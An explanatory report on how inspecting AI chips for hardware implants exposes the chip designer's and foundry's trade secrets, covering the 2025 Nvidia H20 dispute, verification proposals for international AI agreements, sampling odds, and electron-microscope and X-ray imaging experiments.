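# Leakage of proprietary chip design secrets through inspection by a rival

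## What a chip's secrets are and why a rival would inspect it

An AI chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing, and the wires that join them. Buyers cannot see what all of these do, so someone with access to the design or the factory could secretly add a circuit or alter the chip to leak data, weaken its security or disable it. Such a change is called an implant, and researchers also call it a hardware trojan.

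A buyer who fears an implant can inspect the chip. But anyone who looks closely enough to rule out an implant also learns how the rest of the chip works, and may find traces of how the factory made it. Companies guard both as trade secrets. The problem is most serious between rival states. It now matters in practice because few firms can make advanced AI chips, and because several 2025 proposals for verifying international AI agreements would have states rely on chips that a rival designed or made. In this report, the inspecting party is the side that wants assurance, and the inspected party is the side whose chip it examines.

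### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with American export rules. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the regulator said unnamed American experts had claimed that Nvidia could track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia denied the allegations and argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that a hidden control would help hackers and that security comes from internal testing and independent validation.

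It is hard to say what proof would have satisfied the regulator. A document can show that a circuit is absent only if it accounts for every circuit on the chip, and a document that complete would reveal much of the design.

Beijing took the easier course and told companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip. Its notices discouraged use most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That December, *Security woes may loom over H200 in China* (Ma, 2025) reported the same worries about Nvidia's more powerful H200. Washington eased its licensing of the H200 in January 2026, but Beijing restricted imports. By November, about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong and Nvidia had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).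 That article attributes the restrictions to China's wish to depend less on American technology, so fear of implants was at most one of several motives.

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, whether through facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it is one of three chip-security bills that may enter the annual defence bill, and one of its sponsors says Nvidia's representatives privately called the measures feasible. A tracker required by a published law is not an implant, because it isn't hidden, but a Chinese buyer might still wonder what else its circuitry can do.

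China could refuse the H20 because it had other chips to use. A party to an AI agreement may not have that option. If the agreement uses security features inside chips to record what a data centre has computed, each side has to trust the records from the other side's chips. American inspectors would then face the problem the Chinese regulator faced in 2025, perhaps with a chip from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

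### From code to silicon

A chip design takes several forms before it becomes a physical object, and each form holds different secrets. *An Overview of Hardware Security and Trust* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) surveys theft, copying and tampering for every form.

Designers begin by writing register-transfer level code, or RTL, which looks much like a computer program and describes how data moves through the chip at each tick of the clock. Large parts of the code usually come from elsewhere. Hu and colleagues describe a modern chip as hundreds and sometimes thousands of blocks, which the designer collects from its own teams, outside vendors and open-source repositories. The chip designer therefore owns some of the secrets in the RTL, and the suppliers of licensed blocks own others. RTL is the most useful form of the design for a competitor to obtain, because engineers can read it, learn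 why the chip is fast, change it and have it made in a different factory. It is also the easiest place for an insider or a block supplier to add an implant, which every later stage will reproduce.

Software next converts the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates in the chip and the connections between them. The netlist keeps the chip's full function but loses most of the names and comments that made the code readable. A competitor could copy a netlist whole or reconstruct the design's structure from it, though reconstruction takes far more labour than reading RTL. An attacker can also target the conversion software. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers made small changes to an open-source design tool, and the tool then inserted implants by itself.

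Further software places the gates and draws the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Designers usually use ready-made cells for the gates instead of drawing them. The foundry (the company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs) or a specialist supplier has fitted these cells to a particular manufacturing process, so a layout contains the foundry's secrets as well as the designer's. A competitor with access to the same process could clone the chip from its layout without understanding it. The layout would not fit a different process, so a competitor using one would have to make a new layout from the netlist. Anyone who handles the layout file on its way to the factory can alter it, and one published demonstration added just a single capacitor. Checking for tampering conflicts with keeping the design secret because an inspection fine enough to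 notice one extra component among billions also reveals all the others.

The foundry, or a mask maker working with it, uses the layout to produce the masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer. The foundry alters the shapes in the layout to offset the way light blurs at such small scales, and those corrections reflect years of experience. Customers commonly pay for the masks while the foundry keeps and uses them, and contracts settle who owns what. Masks are of little use to a thief without the matching machines and process, but the foundry could print more chips than the customer ordered and sell the surplus. An implant added at this stage never appears in the designer's own files.

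The last form is the die, the finished piece of silicon, which is packaged and tested before a customer receives it. The die carries the layout in physical form, and its materials and dimensions are evidence of the manufacturing process. Competitors can buy a chip and take it apart, a practice known as a teardown. Someone could also swap or alter chips during packaging, testing or shipping. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times made this argument about the H20, citing the head of the security company Qihoo 360, but offered no evidence that anyone had done it. American rules sent the H200 from Taiwan to a testing laboratory in the United States before it could go on to China, and a suspicious buyer will see that as one more stop where the rival handles the chips. The purpose of the stop was to let Washington collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's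 *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

### Design secrets and process know-how

RTL, netlist and layout are design secrets. They are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has all of the information. Process know-how, by contrast, consists of the recipes, settings and experience a foundry uses to make working chips in volume. Only some of it is written down, and the rest is in how the machines are tuned and in the habits of the people who run them.

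Inspecting a die reveals more about a chip's structure than about how it was made. A cross-section can show that a metal film is a few nanometres thick, but not the temperature at which the foundry deposited it, how the foundry kept it even across a whole wafer, or how many chips on that wafer failed. The inspection may still save a rival's engineers a good deal of time by showing which of several possible approaches worked.

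The value of a leak depends on who receives it. A state without an advanced foundry can do little with an advanced chip's layout, but it could learn much from the RTL, because architectural ideas carry over to whatever process it has. A state whose foundries are a few years behind the leaders has more use for the cross-section.

### Whose consent an inspection needs

Nvidia designs the H200 and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. Other companies supply licensed design blocks and the memory that sits beside the processor, and the Dutch company ASML is the only source of the lithography machines that print cutting-edge chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this supply network spans several countries, so any governance of it has to be international from the start.

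A single inspection may need the consent of several parties. Nvidia could agree to show its own RTL, but probably not a supplier's block without that supplier's permission. TSMC has an interest in any layout or image that reveals its cells and its process. ASML has less at risk because a die contains none of its drawings. Governments may also have to agree, under export controls and trade secret law. If one party refuses, the inspection can still go ahead, but part of the declared design will be blank, and the inspecting party will have to decide how much to trust a chip it cannot fully check.

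Consent matters less for getting hold of a chip than for getting its reference design. AsiaOne reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, and in practice a Chinese laboratory could cut one open without permission, regardless of the law or the sales contract. But the laboratory lacks a reference design, the declared layout or netlist to compare the chip against. Without one, its engineers must work out what billions of transistors are for, and then judge whether an unexplained circuit is malicious or only clever. The inspected party has to give up the reference design voluntarily, and that design is a large part of what it most wants to keep secret.

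### Three depths of inspection

Testing from outside leaves the chip intact. The inspecting party feeds in data, checks the results, and measures timing, power use and electromagnetic emissions. This can expose crude implants and badly protected connections. Hu and colleagues mention a 2012 report of a backdoor in the test port of a military-grade programmable chip, through which an attacker could retrieve an encryption key. But nobody can try every input, and an implant triggered by a rare event will probably behave normally throughout the test. Some experimental implants act only in situations the specification doesn't cover, so the chip never violates it. Routine testing cannot detect others, which leave the chip's function unchanged and leak data through slight variations in a signal that stays within its permitted range.

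Outside testing reveals little of a chip's design, but power measurements can expose the secret keys inside it. An attacker who has built a profile of one chip can use it on other copies of the same model.

Imaging the finished chip reveals much more. A laboratory removes the layers one at a time (delayering), photographs each one, usually with an electron microscope, and compares the images with the reference design. This works best for detecting shapes that someone has added, removed or moved, and less well for alterations that only change the electrical behaviour of existing transistors. Delayering also destroys the chip, so the laboratory has to judge a delivery from a sample, which may contain no altered chips if only a few carry an implant. The images also expose the layout of everything in view and traces of the manufacturing process.

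Comparing images of a chip with its reference design also fails to expose an implant that the designer added deliberately, because the implant appears in both. This is a problem for a state inspecting a rival's chip, though not for a company imaging its own product to check on its foundry. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) allow for the possibility that the designer, the manufacturer and the assembler are all untrusted.

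A rival asks for the RTL because it suspects the designer. Reviewers can search the code for logic that has no legitimate purpose and find implants that the designer or a block supplier wrote. They cannot find anything added later, through the design software, the layout, the masks or the packaging, and they have no guarantee that the code they are shown is the code used to make the foundry's masks. A deliberate weakness may also look exactly like an ordinary mistake. Reading RTL exposes nearly all the design secrets in the part under review, though very little process know-how, so it is worth arguing over how large that part has to be. The root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its software, supports most of the chip's other security claims and has little to do with its speed. Reviewing only the root of trust would therefore do the inspected party far less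 harm, but it would miss an implant anywhere else.

The RTL and the images cover different stages, so neither can replace the other. An inspecting party that distrusts both the designer and the foundry needs to read the code, image a random sample of chips, and confirm that the code and the images describe the same circuit. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem. They expect this kind of security to be slow and expensive and to require disclosing a significant amount of intellectual property, though perhaps less than it first appears.

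## What verification proposals say an inspector must see

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would have inspectors count chips, which reveals almost nothing about how a chip works. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include inspections of chip factories, and only four would use verification features inside the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an on-site inspection as a visit to see which chips are present, and considers even that invasive. Harack and colleagues think an inspector relying on human senses would learn the building's layout, what hardware it holds and how the machines connect, but would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive.

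A treaty can also avoid the need to inspect a chip's interior by requiring the chip to be switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which AI hardware must be powered down whenever inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what it is doing. Inspectors then keep checking that it stays off. This keeps the design secret, but no one can use the chip while it is off.

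A chip's interior starts to matter when an agreement relies on the chip's own record of what it has computed. Baker and colleagues see the greatest need for hardware checks when the inspected party operates a chip from a supplier the inspecting party distrusts. An inspecting party that runs its own monitoring equipment has easier options. It can buy from a supplier it trusts, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and compare the answers.

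### The case that states will refuse

Harack and colleagues write that it "may not be politically feasible" for rivals to check how each other's leading chips are designed and produced. TSMC and Nvidia owe their lead partly to trade secrets that such checks could reveal, and their home governments would treat the loss as an economic and even a military risk. Harack and colleagues expect intense pushback unless someone finds a method of checking that protects the secrets.

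Harack and colleagues think that waiting to inspect the finished chip does not help much. They know of no way to image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip, a claim that X-ray imaging experiments test. The inspector must then assume that the surviving chips match the destroyed ones, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two chips are identical.

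The political half of this argument is a reasonable forecast based on incentives, but it concerns the most intrusive arrangement, in which rivals check the whole design and production of the best chips. A government that refused this might still accept a review of one security component. Harack and colleagues also leave open the more intrusive arrangement. They think designers could build verification features into the fastest chips if a protocol kept the secrets safe.

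### From the finished chip back to the design

In the full check that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspected party discloses the relevant parts of the design. The inspecting party confirms that the disclosure is authentic and searches the design for weaknesses, and the two sides then fix or work around any it finds. For hardware, confirming authenticity means comparing the finished chip against the declared layout, and that layout against the declared netlist.

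The inspected party could avoid handing over design files by using published open-source designs, or by submitting its own to a computer that checks them without showing them to anyone. But Baker and colleagues point out that such a computer is secure only if the inspecting party has other reasons to trust the computer's hardware. Someone therefore has to check at least one machine by a more difficult method first.

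To compare the finished chip with its layout, a laboratory has to delayer the chip and image it. An inspecting party that already holds the layout file learns little more about the circuit from the images, but it does get clues about manufacturing, such as how closely the printed shapes follow the drawn ones. The additional secrets exposed are therefore mostly the foundry's.

Comparing the layout with the netlist relies on circuit extraction, in which software recognises the transistors and wires in the drawn shapes and lists how they connect. The result should contain every declared gate and nothing else. That excludes analogue additions such as the lone capacitor in the tampering demonstration mentioned earlier, which a list of logic gates would leave out. Disclosing the netlist alongside the layout reveals little more about the design, since anyone with a complete layout could extract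 the netlist anyway. A bare netlist also hides less than it appears to. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) describes how engineers have moved from working out a circuit's logic by hand to using graph theory and machine learning.

The inspecting party could instead rerun the design software from the RTL to check whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues warn that the software may not produce the same result twice, and they cite an Amazon estimate that one modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A rerun would also expose more than circuit extraction, because the inspecting party would need the RTL and presumably also the designer's software settings and the foundry's cells.

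Between rivals, the designer is a suspect as well as the foundry, so the inspecting party must also search the design itself for implants. Many hardware security researchers don't need this step because they assume an honest designer and a suspect foundry. Baker and colleagues suggest ordinary test cases, teams hired to attack the design, and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification. In 2025 they called formal verification labour-intensive and expected AI to reduce its cost. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) covers tools that automatically identify the security-critical parts of RTL code. These tools could shorten a review, but they still need access to the code.

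Deliberate weaknesses can be very hard to see. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which observers have suspected the National Security Agency of planting subtle flaws. They propose a guarantee processor, a secure chip that sits beside an AI chip and produces verifiable claims about the AI chip's behaviour. They want an international review of the processor's design in which every choice is justified, so that a choice with an ulterior motive stands out.

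Reviewing the register-transfer level (RTL) code and design justification of an open security component reveals no secrets. The same review of a commercial AI chip's computing core would probably be the most damaging disclosure of all, because a competitor would learn what the designers did, why they did it, and perhaps which alternatives failed.

### How much of the chip a review must cover

Baker and colleagues give some reasons why the disclosures might do less harm than they seem to. Companies would gain from greater confidence in their products, which is easy to believe after the H20 dispute, and thieves have reportedly taken much of the leading AI chip technology already. Neither reason reduces the amount of information disclosed.

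Inspectors would have less to review if they examined only the security circuitry, which can be tiny. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design by Petrie in which the circuit that checks digital signatures takes about 9,000 gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors per security block. On a chip with 40 billion transistors, each block would account for about one millionth of the total.

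The review also has to cover how the block fits into the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues note that a root of trust might be a decoy, a clean component that the rest of the chip ignores. To rule this out, the inspecting party has to trace the block's connections and confirm that the chip depends on it. It may also need to delayer and scan the memory that holds the chip's first start-up code, because malicious code can falsely report that it is genuine. Manufacturers often write that code permanently into the chip during production, so nobody can patch a flaw in it later.

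Inspectors would also need to check a chip's performance under agreements that add up how much computing each side has done, because a designer could give false figures for its speed. Baker and colleagues suggest a rough check, which compares the new chip with known ones, and a precise one, which scans the chip to work out how many operations it performs per clock cycle. The precise check requires examining the arithmetic units and memory connections, where much of the commercial value lies. A review can stay small only if both sides accept approximate performance figures.

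*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that international inspectors evaluate the chip design and confirm that a few randomly chosen chips implement it. They might have to repeat such tests throughout the design process. To prevent leaks, it suggests that each country could send a small group of experts who work under strong information security. That would help keep documents from spreading, but the experts would still learn what they read, and some of them would come from the rival state. Repeated visits during development would also show them a product before it goes on sale, when its secrets are most valuable.

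*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check meant to work without showing the inspector the chip design. A gateway on the data centre's outside connections would compute hashes, which are short fingerprints, of all the data passing through and send the inspector only those. Optical splitters would let each side watch the signals, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. The drawback is that the gateway is meant to stop the results of secret computation from leaving the data centre, but does not directly prevent the computation itself.

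Cankaya and colleagues chose this route partly because *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a 2026 survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, found that no single technique gives enough protection. For example, an attacker can swap the die inside a package or alter the impurities that set a transistor's electrical behaviour.

*COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for ordinary buyers, who have no reference design, to test microprocessors. The designer discloses nothing, but the method still tests the chip from outside, and it was proposed for microprocessors rather than AI accelerators.

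### Sample size and leakage

Aarne and Petrie suggest randomly selecting about one in every 1,000 finished devices, testing how they behave, checking that their anti-tampering defences work, and imaging their chips in great detail.

Suppose an attacker slips 1,000 altered devices into production. Each has a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping the sample. All of them escape with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is:

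1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

Aarne and Petrie's footnote mislabels this formula as the probability that none enters the sample, but they correctly read the result, 63 per cent, as the chance of detection.

However, this figure is the chance of picking an altered device, and Aarne and Petrie would let the laboratory save money by imaging only some of the devices it picks. If it images one in ten, the imaging rate drops to one in 10,000 and the chance of imaging an altered device falls below 10 per cent.

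| Altered devices | Chance of imaging at least one, at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |

Whether these odds are good enough depends on what the attacker wants. Aarne and Petrie expect that breaking rules on AI development would take many compromised chips, which would make sampling a serious deterrent. Stealing a powerful model might take only one chip. Harack and colleagues likewise say that a single altered device could be enough in a group of chips that share sensitive data, and they consider it infeasible to guard against that by inspecting finished chips.

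A larger sample improves the odds and reveals hardly any more of the design. Unaltered chips of the same model share the same layout, so fully imaging one die would reveal all of it, though in practice a laboratory would use up several dies. Baker and colleagues note that it needs several samples of each layer to remove noise from the images, and that it could save time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, of which there can be up to 100. Once the laboratory has a clean set of images, further dies show only how much individual chips vary, which hints at how tightly the foundry controls its process.

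The leak therefore depends on how many designs a laboratory opens, and very little on how many chips. Lowering the imaging rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would spare the inspected party a lot of hardware but protect almost none of its secrets, and the other side would lose most of its assurance. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and imaging one in 1,000 of those would destroy about 20,000. A company worried about secrecy should instead bargain over which parts of the die the laboratory may image and how many of its designs the agreement covers, because each new model the laboratory opens exposes another design. This is a good argument for the tiers that Ilhan and colleagues recommend, which reserve the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do most harm, so that the laboratory opens fewer designs.

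The sampling arithmetic also assumes that a laboratory which images an altered chip will notice the alteration. If it notices only half the time, the 63 per cent falls to 39 per cent. None of these proposals gives a measured detection rate. Baker and colleagues worked from existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and Harack and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could map a whole leading-edge chip layer by layer. Experiments on real chips are needed to find out how much of such a chip a laboratory can read, how many dies it ruins in the process and how often it misses a small change.

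## What imaging experiments recover from a finished chip

### Matching photographs to a layout

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) is the best-documented test of whether a laboratory can spot small changes in real chips. The researchers assumed that the designer was honest and that any tampering happened in the factory or in transit. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer generation with denser circuits. One member of the team had designed the chips, so they had the layouts as well as the silicon.

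Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes an experiment in which researchers altered the design layouts because they could not add circuits to finished chips. A "red team" made ten changes to each layout. In four places, the altered layout showed a filler cell, which is padding with no logic, where the chip had a working cell, so the chip appeared to contain an added circuit. In the other six, the layout showed a different logic cell from the one on the chip, to imitate a swap. A "blue team" then had to find the 40 mismatches across all the layouts, among 3.4 million cells.

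Puschner and colleagues milled and etched away the silicon on the underside of each chip until they reached the layer that holds the transistors, then scanned that layer with an electron microscope. They left the wiring above it in place and did not image it. Software compared the images with the layout in two to five hours per chip.

| Generation | Cells | Area | Imaging time | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms |
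|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were among the six swaps on the 28 nm chip. With so few swaps, the true detection rate for swaps on that chip could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent.

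The software also raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them because of dust or debris. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair could hide a whole row of cells. At the 28 nm chip's false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000, and somebody would have to resolve each one.

### What the inspectors needed to know

The blue team did not have to understand the circuits, or even know whether a cell was part of an adder or a cipher. To find added cells, the software looked for vias, the small vertical plugs that connect transistors to the wires above, in places where the layout showed only padding. To find swaps, it used one photographed example of each cell type as a template and flagged any cell that had the same label but looked different.

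The reference files could therefore contain very little. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the public version by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, gives only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label shared by all cells of the same type. It also marks which cells are padding. The files omit the wiring and the function of each cell. An inspected party could hand over a file like this and still let a laboratory check for added and swapped cells, which is the most encouraging result so far for anyone trying to keep a design secret.

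The photographs reveal more than the files do. An engineer who knows the foundry's cells can recognise many of them by shape, despite their anonymous labels. The engineer would then have a parts list and a floor plan, and could probably estimate how much of the chip is used for arithmetic and how much for control, but could not produce a netlist without the wiring.

How deep the photographs go depends partly on the voltage of the microscope's beam. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues report in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection* that a 5-kilovolt beam aimed at the back of a chip shows the transistor regions, while a 10-kilovolt beam also starts to show the layers beyond, including metal wiring. An inspected party that agrees to photographs of only the transistor layer would therefore have to monitor the voltage as well as the pictures.

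Vashistha and colleagues compared quick, rough images of a smart card chip with slow, careful images of the same chip, rather than with a layout file. They edited the rough images to simulate implants. Their method could use a trusted specimen in place of the layout file, but two rivals will seldom have a specimen that both trust.

Checking only the transistor layer also misses some tampering. An attacker could reroute a wire in the metal layers above without touching any cell, which would leave the transistor layer unchanged. Detecting this requires photographing the metal layers, which a competitor needs to see to reconstruct the design.

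### Cells that look alike

The red team chose its changes at random, but a real attacker would choose the ones that are hardest to see. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images to find out how hard to see such changes can be.

One method reduced each cell to the positions of its vias and averaged 50 examples of each type to remove noise. It found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms for swaps fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip. They rose slightly on the 40 nm chip and passed 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software misclassified bright blemishes as vias.

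Dorschel and colleagues then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. In the 28 nm cell library, five pairs had identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each, and the 65 nm library had none, though some of its pairs came close. Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. An attacker could swap one for the other without moving a wire. The researchers showed in a simulated design that a few such swaps could defeat a small processor's access controls.

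The result of 37 out of 40 therefore measures how well the blue team caught a careless attacker. A sharper microscope would reduce the noise, but the two cells would still look the same. Imaging that reveals the impurities in the silicon could distinguish some of the pairs, though Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly across a whole chip. Their prediction that newer generations will have more look-alikes is a guess based on four libraries, only one of them at 28 nm.

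The remedy has little effect on the chip's size or speed if the designer applies it early. When Dorschel and colleagues told the design software to avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, the chip grew by 0.013 per cent and slowed by 0.047 per cent. Any look-alike cell in the finished chip would then stand out, because the layout would contain no cell that it resembles. An inspecting party could make this a condition of future purchases without seeing any secrets, but it would not help with chips that already exist.

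### From photographs to a netlist

A rival who wants to copy a chip needs the connections as well as the cells. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering and describe how a laboratory gets from a packaged chip to a netlist:

1. It removes the package, usually with acid, and often cuts one chip in half to see what each layer consists of and how thick it is. This tells the laboratory which chemicals and polishing methods to use.
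2. It delayers the other chips, keeping the surface flat and stopping before it damages the layer below, and photographs each layer as a grid of overlapping tiles.
3. Software joins the tiles into one picture per layer and lines the layers up.
4. Software marks every wire, via and transistor in the pictures.
5. Software identifies the gates, often by matching them against a library of known cell shapes, and traces the wires between them. The result is the netlist.

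The cross-section made in the first step reveals the foundry's choice of materials and dimensions before anyone has looked at the circuit. The laboratory needs this information for practical reasons, even if it has no interest in copying the process. Photographing a chip from behind avoids most of this exposure.

The later steps are prone to error. A patch of residue can look like a wire, and polishing too far can remove a real one. Karadağ and colleagues report that a perfect result takes several copies of the chip. Vashistha and colleagues say more than tens are needed, because a laboratory ruins many while learning to strip them.

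Machine learning has helped most with marking the wires. Older software needed retuning for each new chip, and sometimes for each layer. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted a general image model from Meta, using pictures of 48 metal layers from 14 chips with structures from about 200 nm down to 20 nm. They counted the mistakes that would change the circuit: broken wires, false connections, nonexistent wires and missed wires.

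| Test | Errors per 100 metal lines | Best earlier method they could reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the seven chips used in training | 0.72 | 4.44 |
| Seven chips not used in training | 5.53 | 22.25 |
| New images, after training on all 14 chips | 0.62 | not tested |

Training the final model took 69 hours on one Nvidia H100, and the model can run on consumer hardware. Preparing and photographing a chip can still take weeks or months, so this lab work is now the slow part. It also causes many of the remaining errors, for example when polishing tears out vias or leaves only the outline of a wire.

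An error rate of 0.62 per cent would leave few mistakes in a small circuit but about six million in a chip with a billion metal lines. A rival who wants a working copy has to correct them, but one who only wants to know how the designers arranged the chip can tolerate most of them. An inspector looking for one malicious wire can't. The inspector can check each disagreement against a reference layout if there is one, but otherwise has to find the wire among millions of misread ones.

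### From a netlist to what the circuit does

A newly extracted netlist does not show which gates belong together, so analysts start by grouping them. Gates inside one functional block tend to have many connections to each other, and the storage elements that hold a single number usually share the same control signals. Analysts can also use the distance between cells, because designers place related cells close together.

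The analysts then compare each group with a library of familiar circuits, such as adders and counters. Where they find a likely match, they can use formal verification to prove that the two circuits behave identically. They treat the control logic separately, working out which states it can be in and what makes it change state. Combining the control logic with the arithmetic gives a description of the procedure the circuit carries out, but a person then has to work out what the procedure is for.

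Karadağ and colleagues found no automated system that covers the whole process. Most published work deals with grouping and matching. Almost all methods need an error-free netlist, which imaging does not supply. The only published approach to the last step is manual work by experts. The reviewers also tried to repeat results from the papers with released tools or data, and reproduced the main findings of only seven papers.

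This gives the inspected party some protection, but it may not last. The survey of papers ended in December 2025, and this kind of analysis is mostly software work, which AI systems are quickly getting better at. A laboratory that keeps its images can analyse them again years later with better tools. States may also already be able to do more than public research shows. Karadağ and colleagues note that practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain work because of the cost of the equipment, and that tools and data are released less often for papers with defence or industry ties than for others.

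### X-rays and the claim that inspection must destroy the chip

X-ray ptychography is the main challenge to Harack and colleagues' view that imaging a whole AI chip destroys it. A narrow X-ray beam steps across the sample in overlapping spots, and a detector records how each spot scatters the beam. A computer then reconstructs the image from these recordings, so no lens limits its sharpness. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image without removing the chip's layers.

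X-ray imaging can resolve a chip's circuits well enough to be useful. In 2017 Holler and colleagues imaged circuits from a 22 nm process at a resolution of 14.6 nm, according to *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022). In 2019 they imaged circuits from a 16 nm process at 18.9 nm, using a version of the technique suited to flat objects, as *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports. Such a scan uses several hundred beam positions at each of a few thousand viewing angles.

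High-resolution X-ray imaging is too slow to scan a whole chip easily. One scan at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays), took 35 hours, according to *High-resolution three-dimensional imaging of topological textures in single-diamond networks* (2023). The sample was not a chip, but the time gives a sense of scale. If a scan of that length covered a patch of chip 0.1 millimetres on each side, which is a generous assumption, then imaging Nvidia's H200 die, which measures about 800 square millimetres, would take 80,000 scans and more than 300 years at one beamline.

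Laboratory machines do not need a synchrotron, but they resolve less detail. Commercial X-ray tools typically resolve 300 nm to 1 micrometre, and *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) concludes that the industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm in-house. With an earlier detector, the machine in that study needed about 240 hours to image one region. The highest-resolution laboratory tools require destructive sample preparation, according to *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (2022).

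So Harack and colleagues are right about whole AI chips, but X-rays might still work for a small part of one. The signature-checking block described earlier has roughly 40,000 transistors. At the H200's average density of about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, it would fill a square only 20 micrometres across. Scanning only that square would also keep the rest of the design out of the images. But none of these X-ray experiments tried to find an implant, and a scan of the block alone would not show whether the rest of the chip uses it.

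A scanned chip might not be fit for use afterwards either. Xi, Khan and colleagues warn in *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration* that X-rays can corrupt the contents of storage devices. This is relevant to AI processors because they share a package with memory.

### Camouflage and logic locking

Some designers make their chips hard to copy. Circuit camouflage uses cells that look the same under a microscope but do different jobs, so a copier cannot tell which is which. Logic locking adds gates that make the chip give wrong answers until the owner loads a secret key after manufacture, so a foundry that makes surplus chips cannot sell them. Both techniques can also make it harder to add an implant, since an attacker who doesn't understand a circuit will struggle to alter it usefully. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines logic locking with layout changes for this purpose.

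Designers add camouflage deliberately, but it causes an honest inspector the same problem as the look-alike cells. The photographs match the layout whichever cell is present, so the laboratory cannot confirm what the circuit does.

Logic locking makes it harder to search a design for implants, because the same gates behave differently under different keys. Reviewers need the key to know how the chip will behave. They also need to know that the chips in use hold only that key, since a second key could switch on behaviour they never reviewed. Giving them the key removes much of the lock's protection. Photographs of a locked chip can still be matched to its layout, because the gates that locking adds appear in both.

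The two sides could agree that the designer will keep the security block free of camouflage and locking but protect the computing core as it likes. Dorschel and colleagues want foundries to go further and ensure that no two cell types share a via pattern. That would help inspectors. It would also help copiers, though probably not much, because a few cell types that happen to look alike were never a serious obstacle to copying.

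### The gap between test chips and AI chips

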